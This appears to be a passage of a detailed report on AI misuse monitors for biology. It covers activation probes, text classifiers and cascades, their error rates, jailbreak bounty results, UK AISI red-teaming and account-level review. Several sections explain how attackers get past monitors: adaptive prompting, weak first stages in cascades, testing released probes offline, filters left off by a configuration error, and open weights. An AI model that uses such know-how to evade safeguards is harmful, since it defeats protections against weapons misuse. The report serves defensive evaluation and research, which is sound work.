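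Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, which is more false positives on long prompts. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate ten-token windows. If their errors were independent, the false positive rate per window would have to be about one in nine million to keep the rate for the whole prompt at 1%. Errors in neighbouring text are related, so the real requirement is less strict, but the many chances for error explain why the EMA probe flagged so many long harmless prompts. Biologists often give models whole papers or collections of papers, so a biology probe would need testing on those. Testing on code is a poor substitute because code contains little of the vocabulary that sets off a biology monitor.

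### Conversations that become harmful over several turns

The rolling-window probe did much worse on multi-turn conversations, where it missed about twice as many attacks as Flash. A harmful request in a long prompt can still fit in a short passage, but the purpose of a conversation may be clear only from several messages together, and no ten-token window contains them all.

The activations in a late window can still contain evidence from earlier messages, because the model computes them from the whole conversation. But the probe has to learn to use this evidence, and the team had few multi-turn attacks to train it on. Pooling over the whole conversation doesn't solve the problem by itself, since the ordinary attention probe, which does this, missed even more attacks.

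Flash's advantage is also less clear because it flagged 19.7% of the harmless conversations, compared with 11.5% for the probe. These percentages imply that there were only 61 harmless conversations, of which Flash flagged 12 and the probe flagged seven. Kramár and colleagues did not report results for the two at the same false positive rate on these conversations. The EMA probe missed the fewest attacks in the table, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations.

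### Hazards outside the text of one conversation

A probe applied to a single conversation can't combine evidence from several, because the model computes activations only from the text it receives in that conversation. A text classifier has the same limit if it receives only the current conversation. Wintermute and colleagues expect serious misuse of biology agents to involve many exchanges, with laboratory work between them, so the evidence may well be spread over weeks of sessions that could each look like ordinary research.

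Monitoring accounts over time could help, but the evidence would often remain weak. Suppose a certain kind of session is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from a legitimate user. Ten such sessions, if independent, would multiply the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, that raises the chance to only about 1%. Sessions from one user are not independent, because a virologist may ask about the same pathogen every day, so the evidence would be weaker than this calculation suggests.

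A hazard can also lie in data attached to a request, such as the files in Wintermute and colleagues' red-team tasks. A text classifier can process a genetic sequence as a string of letters but may not be able to identify what the sequence does. A probe can help only if the guarded model recognises the sequence's function.

Either monitor also has to keep scoring while an agent works, because the danger may become apparent only after the agent has analysed the file. Software that compares sequences with known hazards could provide evidence that neither monitor has. Firms that make DNA can also screen orders and may catch a dangerous sequence that went unnoticed in the conversation.

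## Can a determined attacker defeat them?

A determined attacker can probably defeat them, given enough skill and time. British government testers have found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested, though biology safeguards took them much longer to beat than most others. A system that combines a probe with a text classifier has the best record in Anthropic's own attack tests, but the counts are too small to attribute that to the probe. In a test on cyberattacks, Google's chosen probe did very well against known jailbreaks but badly against newly written ones.

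### Why fixed test sets overstate security

Most detection results so far come from fixed collections of attacks. A real attacker can see whether the system blocks an attempt, then try something else.

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) formally defines an attack as non-adaptive if the attacker builds it without using the monitor's output, even if they learn from the guarded model's refusals. An adaptive attacker also exploits knowledge of the monitor. By this definition, the 7,000 weapons-related exchanges that Anthropic used to compare its monitors are non-adaptive for the probe, because the people who wrote them were attacking something other than the probe.

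A fixed test also measures the average attack, while an attacker only needs the best one. The all-layer probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4% on those exchanges. Suppose an attacker has 200 ideas, each with an independent 1.4% chance of working:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − 0.014)^200 ≈ 94%

If the idea that works is universal, the attacker can reuse it for nearly every later question, so the 1.4% figure no longer describes the risk.

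Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack monitors on two sets of disguised requests that were not in the probes' training data. They made the first set by applying publicly known jailbreaks to attack prompts. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new disguise for each attack, and the team checked that the guarded model's reply was harmful.

| Monitor | Known jailbreaks missed | New red-team prompts missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
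|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-window attention probe, as selected | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Rolling-window attention probe with MultiMax pooling | 3.6% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 33.9% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.6% | 41.8% | 25.5% |

The selected probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did, but it missed twice as many of the new prompts. A developer who saw only the results for known jailbreaks would have thought the probe was clearly the safer choice.

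The comparison with Flash is somewhat unfair to probes, because Flash flagged twice as many harmless security questions as the selected probe. Pro flagged the same share as that probe and missed 34% of the new prompts. With MultiMax pooling, the probe came close to Flash on both measures. So the disadvantage of using activations looks more like 2 to 9 percentage points than 22.

The 42% is still worrying, because the attacker was weak. The team calls this test adaptive red-teaming, but Gemini wrote each prompt in a single attempt and got no feedback. An earlier, more complicated version used feedback, but the team dropped it because it wasn't significantly better. A person who could watch the monitor's decisions for weeks might do much better than either version.

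### What a bug bounty measures

In red-teaming, people attack the real system and see how it responds, and a bug bounty pays them when they succeed. This gives an estimate of how much work a successful attack takes, which is closer to what a developer wants to know than the share of old attacks a monitor stops.

In their 2026 tests, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave each attacker eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and asked for one strategy that worked on all of them. To grade the replies, the team had an unguarded model answer each question, then had a language model turn the key information into a checklist. A reply counted as a success if it met at least half as many items as the unguarded model's answer. The team called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

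vulnerability rate = 1,000 × (high-risk vulnerabilities / attempts)

The grading measures detail because getting past a monitor often makes the answer worse. The team used GPQA, a graduate-level science test, to measure this effect for two attacks of the kind that had beaten its earlier classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. The gap between the attacks worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find methods that damage answers less.

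The emphasis on attacks that work across many questions comes from an assumption about how people would build a weapon. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It acknowledges some uncertainty, because someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. In that case, the bounty would be at least partly aimed at the wrong kind of attack.

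These are the results for the four systems whose costs and refusal rates appeared earlier:

| System | Guarded model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompt and reply | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
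| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Probe, then a text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe.

### How much the falling rate proves

The rate fell by 73% from the oldest system to the newest. About 72% of that fall came from the switch to an exchange classifier, before Anthropic added a probe.

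The bounty turned up one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the probe system, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts. That range includes the measured rates of all four systems. A test of this size would find at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time if the probe system were as weak as the oldest system, and about 48% of the time if it were only as strong as the two-stage text classifiers. The bounty is therefore modest evidence that the probe system is stronger than the oldest system, and almost no evidence that it improved on the system just before it.

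Discovery times don't help much either. The one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which according to the paper is the longest minimum time for any of the systems. But the shortest of thirteen times will usually be shorter than a single time. The average for the two-stage text classifiers was 33 hours.

The guarded models also differed, and Sonnet 4.5, the newest, may be better at refusing by itself. The team argues that the classifiers matter far more than the model. The earlier work by Sharma and colleagues supports this, since it found that refusal training made little difference to determined attackers.

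The bounty terms changed before the last two tests. Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave attackers sample questions with their grading checklists. These changes should have made attacks easier to develop, which makes the later results slightly more impressive. Other changes could have lowered the rate artificially. The new terms paid less for attacks that worked on only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting an attack that worked on six of the eight. Attackers also no longer had to spend credits, so they could send more attempts for each real idea. The probe system received about 114 attempts per hour of work, so many were probably automated or slight variations on one another.

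The last two systems both had the new terms, so the comparison between them is the cleanest in the table, but it includes only six vulnerabilities in total.

### What people outside the bounty found

Nobody in the bounty found an attack that got all eight questions answered past the two-stage text classifiers. However, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result therefore can't rule out that better-equipped attackers would succeed.

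The first generation of classifiers has a similar history. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the original bounty on the prototype, but Anthropic later reported that people had found one in a bounty on that generation, and testers found four in the 2026 tests of an updated version. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak for the system with the probe came at a similarly early stage.

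The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that every leading system the team tested was vulnerable. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

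General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's explanation that the differences usually come from how much effort and money a company puts into its defences. So a developer can't expect a smarter model to be harder to jailbreak, but can make jailbreaking take longer by working on the safeguards.

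A well-organised group can still jailbreak a model quickly. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies' team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In February, UK AISI had introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The bounty results measure human effort, which automation can greatly reduce.

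Developers can learn from these failures. UK AISI reports that joint biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company used such findings to improve its classifiers.

### Are activations harder to manipulate than text?

Anthropic claimed when it announced the newest system that probes are "harder to fool" than other monitors. It argued that an attacker can write a prompt that tricks Claude into giving a bad answer, but has much less control over Claude's internal representations.

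Some evidence suggests that probes make attacks harder. In Anthropic's tests, the probe and the text classifier missed different attacks, so a disguise that fooled the text classifier often failed against the probe. He et al. fine-tuned models to communicate in disguised text, and probes trained on the original models still detected harmful requests with an AUROC of about 0.99. The system with a probe also had the lowest vulnerability rate in the bounty.

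None of this tests the claim directly. People developed those disguises to get past text classifiers or human readers, so it isn't surprising that they worked less well on a different kind of monitor. If attackers had spent the same effort on the probe, the result might have been reversed. The bounty doesn't show which monitor is harder to defeat either, because every attacker faced the probe and the text classifier together.

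Even if a disguised request leaves the dangerous content in the activations, the probe's score may not stay high. In Mishra and colleagues' results on reworded requests, for example, probes just before the reply mostly tracked whether the model was about to refuse. A successful jailbreak stops the model from refusing, so it could also lower the score of such a probe.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, also at Anthropic, were more cautious in 2025, warning that probes might do relatively worse than text classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model being attacked. The same prompt determines both the model's answer and the probe's input. With a separate text classifier, the attacker has to influence two models that process the text differently.

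Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and cite work arguing that doing so is extremely hard and perhaps impossible. This applies to both their probes and their language-model monitors. Other researchers have also shown that attackers can evade activation monitors, so Anthropic's claim can only be about how much effort evasion takes. No published test has measured that effort for a probe used alone on biology requests. The evidence that activations provide a different signal from text is currently much stronger than the evidence that they are harder to fool.

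One proposed defence makes each monitor depend on a secret key, so that an attacker who knows the design still can't reproduce the monitor they face. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* argues that this makes evasion substantially harder, but it considers only attackers who cannot query the monitor, whereas chatbot users can usually find out whether their request went through.

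### A reported blind spot and its withdrawn repair

Mitra (2026) reported a more specific weakness in June, in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, but added a note in November explaining that errors in the evaluation code meant the experiments supported neither the weakness nor the proposed repair. Mitra had reported that one kind of attack regularly got past all the tested defences that check the activations only once, when the model has finished processing the prompt, and that a probe on the first few tokens of the reply fixed the problem.

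A theoretical argument remains, which Mitra says does not depend on the experiments. It concerns defences that compare the activations x at one layer with a reference R, meaning a region typical of harmless requests:

intervene only if similarity(x, R) < τ

If an attack produces activations similar enough to R, the defence does nothing. Checking again at every token doesn't help as long as the activations stay that close to R.

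This is true almost by definition, and it leaves open the important question of whether an attacker can produce such activations and still get a useful answer. The paper relied on the withdrawn experiments to show that one can. Scoring the reply as well as the prompt is still sensible for other reasons, but a developer can't use Mitra's results to estimate how much it helps.

### The first stage limits the whole cascade

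Most conversations never reach a cascade's second stage, so that stage can't correct the first stage's misses. An attack is caught only if both stages respond:

P(caught) = P(first stage escalates) × P(second stage flags it, once escalated)

If the first stage escalates 99% of known attacks and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches 94%. But if an attacker finds a method that the first stage escalates only 20% of the time, the cascade catches at most 20% of those attacks, even with a perfect second stage.

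Averaging the two scores doesn't remove this limit. Imagine an attack on the system in the bounty that scores −3 on the probe and would score 8 on the text classifier, with a final threshold of 0. With that system's weights of 55% and 45%, the average is

0.55 × (−3) + 0.45 × 8 = 1.95

so the system would block it. But if the probe only escalates conversations that score above −2, the text classifier never runs. Using different monitors together protects best when both of them check everything, and a cascade gives up some of that protection to reduce costs.

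Cunningham, Peng and colleagues pointed out that even a slightly weaker first stage could give an attacker a significant advantage. Two first stages that score almost the same on a fixed test set may differ greatly in how easy it is to find attacks that they reliably let through. This applies to any first stage. The system for which outside experts found universal jailbreaks used a small text classifier as its first stage, and it isn't known whether a probe would have done better or worse against them.

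A developer can lower the first stage's threshold, but this escalates more traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the threshold for their two-stage text classifiers so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. A threshold chosen using known attacks may still be too high to catch new ones.

Another option is to send a small random sample of cleared conversations to the second stage anyway. If the sample is 1% and an attacker needs 50 separate conversations, the chance that the second stage checks at least one is

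1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

With a text classifier that uses 25% as much computation as the guarded model, this adds only 0.25%. It wouldn't stop most individual answers, but it could expose a method someone used for weeks, if the text classifier recognised it.

### Getting access without the monitor

An attacker may not need to evade the classifier, because even a perfect one is no help if a configuration error stops it from running. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software can work as well as a jailbreak.

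Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months, according to the company's August Risk Report, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access to the platforms through outside vendors. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that came from neither its own teams nor planned red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have got hired by one of the vendors, and that person would have needed no jailbreaking skill to use the model.

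An attacker who has a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, can run it on their own computers without the monitor. Mitra notes this limit for defences that act on activations, and it applies equally to a separate text classifier. The attacker can also experiment for as long as they like without the developer seeing.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, start from that position. Davies reported that they were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. A company that hosts an open-weight model can put a probe on its own service, but this only stops people who use that service. For everyone else, any remaining protection has to be in the weights, for example because the developer filtered hazardous biology out of the training data.

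For closed models, the monitor is therefore only as good as the security around the weights. In its February report, Anthropic judges that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its more capable models. That judgement does not cover sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers.

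## How do developers use these monitors in their products?

Anthropic has tested a probe for biological weapons requests on real traffic. Google has put misuse probes into Gemini, but its published tests cover only cyberattacks. OpenAI has described a biology monitor that works on text alone. None of these monitors can establish why someone is asking, so developers also review accounts and offer vetted scientists looser restrictions.

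### One exchange through Anthropic's cascade

In December 2025, Anthropic tested its newest cascade on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. Suppose that traffic included the pharmacology student's question about snake venom.

Sonnet 4.5 processes the question and starts to write. At each token, the probe uses the model's activations to update its score. Most exchanges never reach the probe's threshold, and the system does nothing more with them. The student's exchange might reach it because the subject is toxins. The system would then send the exchange to a text classifier, as it does with 5.5% of exchanges.

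The text classifier processes the text from scratch. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe an exchange classifier that scores the prompt first, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the model generates them. The classifier keeps its computations for the prompt in memory so that it doesn't have to repeat them for every batch.

For escalated exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

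final score = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_text

If the final threshold is 0 and the probe gives the student's exchange a score of 2, the text classifier can clear it only by scoring it below

−(0.55 / 0.45) × 2 ≈ −2.4

If the text score is −4, the final score is −0.7 and the student gets the answer. If the text score is −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system flags the exchange, even though the text classifier alone would have let it through. A slightly negative text score is therefore not enough to clear an exchange with a high probe score.

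Each monitor's influence on the result depends on its weight and on how widely its scores vary. The probe has a slightly larger weight, but if the text classifier's scores vary twice as much as the probe's, the text classifier has more influence.

Anthropic designed this system for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together and did not report how many of its flags concerned biology.

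### Does Fable use a probe for biology?

Anthropic released Fable 5 six months later, but its descriptions of the model's biology safeguards don't establish whether they include this cascade.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes two layers of classifiers. The first blocks harmful chemical and biological use, and Anthropic has put it on all its recent frontier models. The second, which is new, triggers on broader topics, including biology and chemistry, and sends those requests to an Opus model. The passage that introduces the layers doesn't specify whether either uses text, activations or both.

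In August, Anthropic called the biology classifiers "smaller, automated AI systems". That sounds more like a fine-tuned language model than a weighted sum of activations, but it could also describe a probe. The Fable 5.1 announcement does not mention probes for biology. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models describes the added safeguards by the tasks they prevent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the next version, explains who can use the model and how long Anthropic keeps their data, but not how the monitors work. The December 2025 test is therefore good evidence that the cascade can run on real traffic, but not that it protects Fable.

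The card for Fable 5 covers some monitoring of activations, which Anthropic used in the alignment assessment to look for signs that the model knew it was misbehaving or being tested. That work examined the model's own conduct, so it differs from a misuse safeguard such as a biology monitor, which has to judge what a user is asking for.

Anthropic has published more about its defences against cyber misuse than about those against biological misuse. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it announced six new probes to detect cyber misuse. The Fable 5 card also has separate sections on attacks on the cyber safeguards by UK AISI, bug bounty participants and Anthropic's own staff. Its chapter on chemical and biological risk covers what the model can do, but has no equivalent section on how well the biology classifiers resist attack. This is a serious omission, because Anthropic judges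 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

### Google's probes and its biology filter

Kramár and colleagues report that their research informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in the public versions of Gemini. This is stronger evidence of use in a product than a shadow test. But all their published results are about cyberattacks, and a biology probe would need its own training data and threshold.

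Success on cyberattacks may not carry over to biology. When He and colleagues trained a version of Google's chosen design for biology, it did badly once the harmless conversations were also about biology. Google may have solved this with better data or a different design, but we can't tell from the cyber results.

Google has some kind of automated biology filter, which caused Gemini's rising refusal rate in the BioTIER tests. Marshall and colleagues tested the model from outside, so they could see that the filter had blocked a prompt but not what information it used. Either a text classifier or a probe could have produced the same refusals.

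### OpenAI's two text stages

OpenAI described its biology monitor in the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can do tasks on a computer. A fast classifier first checks whether the conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model, which works through the problem in writing before it answers, compares the reply with a list of biological threats and determines whether the user may see the reply.

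OpenAI's system resembles Anthropic's cascade, but its first stage only has to recognise biology, while Anthropic's probe estimates whether an exchange is dangerous. Recognising a subject is much easier than recognising danger, so OpenAI's first stage should miss less. An attacker has to hide that the conversation is about biology at all to get past it.

The disadvantage is that nearly everything a biologist writes goes to the second stage. If 1% of traffic is about biology, the reasoning model must check at least 10,000 exchanges in every million. That is fewer than the 55,000 that Anthropic's probe would escalate, but a reasoning model may need far more computation per exchange.

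A topic classifier does little harm to honest users if it only selects conversations for a closer check, but much more if its decision is final. Fable 5's original biology classifier worked much like a topic classifier whose decisions were final. In OpenAI's design, the first stage can be broad because the second can still clear a harmless request.

OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine research tasks that Wintermute and colleagues gave GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have changed the filter's design since 2025, so we can't tell from this result which stage was responsible.

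OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing tested probes on GPT-4o in the same year. Their results made a probe a plausible addition to the text stages, but the system OpenAI described for biology did not include one.

### Why the gaps in disclosure matter

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private, because a list of blocked topics or an exact threshold could help an attacker. Disclosing whether a biology monitor uses activations would help an attacker much less, since outsiders can't compute a closed model's activations. It would also let other researchers know whether the published weaknesses of probes apply to a product that millions of people use.

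Oversight in the United States depends largely on what companies volunteer. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls to replace voluntary consultations between AI developers and federal officials with government reviews and safety standards. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for severe security risks. Reviewers could examine a monitor's design and its error rate among biologists without publishing either.

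### What developers of open-weight models can do

A developer that publishes a model's weights can publish a monitor with them, but can't make anyone run it. The developer also has no record of what people ask the model on their own computers, and can't close a user's account for misuse. Once someone has downloaded the model, the developer can't withdraw it if a new kind of misuse appears.

A company that hosts the model for customers has more options. It can train its own probe, keep logs and ban users. The original developer could save hosts some work by releasing a probe trained on that version of the model, although a host that fine-tuned the model would have to retest the probe.

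Releasing a probe makes it easier to evade, though. An attacker could run the model and probe on their own computer, try thousands of prompts, and send the ones that score low to any host that relies on the same probe. Published text classifiers have the same weakness. A host can reduce this risk by training a private probe on different data.

Hosts could also use a free text classifier, but even the best one that LatchBio tested on biology was barely more accurate than a monitor that never flagged anything.

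### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flagged request is to refuse it or stop the reply. Fable 5 usually passes the request to another model instead, depending on how the user reached Fable. In Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps, the newest Opus model answers and the user gets a notice naming that model. The Messages API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, doesn't switch models by default. A laboratory that builds its own research tool on Fable therefore has to plan for requests that Fable won't complete.

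Sending a flagged request to a fallback model is gentler than refusing it, but this protects the public only if the second model is clearly less capable or has strong safeguards of its own. The capability gap between models may be narrowing. In Anthropic's 24-hour protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. This single test covers one skill and doesn't measure help with weapons. Still, if the second model is nearly as good at the work, most of the protection has to come from its own monitors.

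A developer can also act on the whole account. The appropriate response depends on how much damage a mistaken flag would do:

| Response | What an honest user loses | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One answer, or an interrupted task | Try again, or use another company's model |
| Fallback | Some quality | Use the weaker model's answer |
| Human review | Some privacy | Continue until a reviewer finds the pattern |
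| Account ban | The whole service | Open another account |

A single flag is rarely enough to justify a ban. In the earlier example, about 2% of flags were correct. If each flag came from a different person, banning everyone flagged would remove more than 50 honest users for each attacker. A flag is more useful as a reason to review the account's other activity.

Developers can check past conversations for misuse only if they have stored them. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections against weapons misuse in May 2025, its plan included offline monitoring and threat intelligence as well as real-time classifiers. Anthropic now requires users of its Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse.

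Many companies don't want an AI developer to hold their confidential research, so Anthropic planned to introduce a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from autumn 2026. Prompts and replies stay in the customer's own cloud storage, where automated monitors can check them. If a conversation needs human review, the customer does it by default.

Letting a drug company review its own flags should work well when one employee misuses the company's account. It would be a much weaker safeguard if the company itself wanted to hide its work, because the reviewers would be the people responsible for the flagged requests. Anthropic could reduce this problem by checking customers carefully before giving them this option.

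### Five cases that a classifier couldn't settle

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a detailed account of what account-level review can find. It includes five cases of scientists whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic did not assert that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names. It did so partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

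| Case | Field | What the classifiers did | What the investigation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virology | Blocked the original requests | A platform was giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude, and some had military links |
| 2 | Virology | Restricted such work on stronger models, so all of it took place on weaker ones | One researcher had exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks |
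| 3 | Virology | Allowed the work | The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers |
| 4 | Toxins | Allowed most of the work | The research had state support, in a country where international assessments had raised concerns about similar work |
| 5 | Toxins | Allowed most of the work | The research had state support, and the user wanted progress reports kept vague |

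In the first case, a text classifier or a probe that judged only the exchange had already done its job. The review began because the combination of the request's subject and the institution's military ties was worrying. The review led Anthropic to the platform, whose operator had arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. One company's refusal may only move the work to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other affected AI developers and with governments.

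The operator regained access within days of the ban, and Claude later helped edit papers from the same line of research. Anthropic nevertheless concludes from the first two cases that its classifiers robustly protect the subjects they cover. The blocks in May support this, but the later editing suggests that related work can still get through in another form.

The evidence from the second case is also indirect. Anthropic argues that its safeguards forced the researcher onto Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which could offer little more than clerical help. That is plausible, since every exchange took place on those models. But the company doesn't describe any failed attempts on stronger models, so the researcher might have chosen the weaker ones out of habit or because they cost less. Either way, the research programme ran for weeks, and no single message would have revealed it.

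The third case shows why an account can be hard to review. Many unconnected people used the account, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One of them had Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour. A reviewer who treated the account as one person would have mixed that application with unrelated work, and averaging an automated score over the account could have hidden it.

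That application is also awkward for Anthropic's fallback policy. Fallback played no part in it, but the customer used Opus 5, the model that then handled biology requests blocked on Fable 5. The classifiers allowed the application because its stated aim was to make a virus weaker. The same knowledge could help someone make a virus stronger.

In the toxin cases, the classifiers let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons. Both projects studied new molecules with possible medical uses. Anthropic had more reason for concern once it knew about the state support and, in the fifth case, the vague reports. These signals are far from proof, because governments fund most kinds of biology and scientists often keep unpublished results vague.

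Anthropic didn't have to resolve that doubt in the toxin cases, because it banned the accounts for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer service. If a scientist in a supported country had done the same research, the company would have had to either restrict someone for work that might well be legitimate or allow it and accept the risk.

The five cases were also selected as the most notable ones. In a separate search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, so a rule that treated every such institution as a threat would mostly have caught harmless work. The five cases don't test Anthropic's strictest safeguards, because none involved Fable or Mythos.

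### Verified access for life scientists

Anthropic concludes from these cases that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users it has vetted. The company also has a commercial interest in vetting, since it can then sell capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. But the toxin cases support its conclusion, because any classifier strict enough to stop them would also have stopped a great deal of drug research.

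Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. It initially limited Mythos 5.1 to organisations in the United States, but planned to add international partners. By the time it released Mythos 5.2, life scientists could apply through the programme. Safeguards for other subjects, such as hacking, stay in place for participants.

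OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar programme for institutions. OpenAI considers an applicant's biosafety, security and intended use before giving more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. It still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse. Only selected institutions that already have a service agreement can take part, and they apply through their OpenAI account representative. Independent researchers and small university laboratories without an agreement therefore still face the standard safeguards, which OpenAI acknowledges can cause researchers considerable friction.

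Vetting works by changing who is asking. Suppose that among people with detailed virology questions, there is one attacker for every 1,000 legitimate scientists. If vetting admits 90% of the scientists and 5% of the attackers, the ratio among approved users becomes

(1 × 0.05) : (1,000 × 0.90) = 1 : 18,000

Attackers are now 18 times rarer, so at an unchanged threshold an even larger share of the monitor's flags would be mistakes. It therefore makes sense to set a higher threshold for this group or restrict fewer subjects. But the few attackers who get through then have a more capable model with fewer restrictions.

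The 5% is also a guess, and the September cases suggest it could be too low. The people involved were working scientists, and the researcher in the second case was affiliated with a credible institution. They might have passed a check of their degrees and employers. It is easier to verify who someone is and where they work than to predict what they, or the government that funds them, will do with the results.

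Monitors have to keep running after a user is approved, but with a different policy. This is easy with probes because a developer can train one set of probe weights for the public and another for verified virologists, then run either on the same activations with almost no extra compute. A developer that uses a fine-tuned text classifier might need a second model, or a classifier that can follow a written policy for each group.
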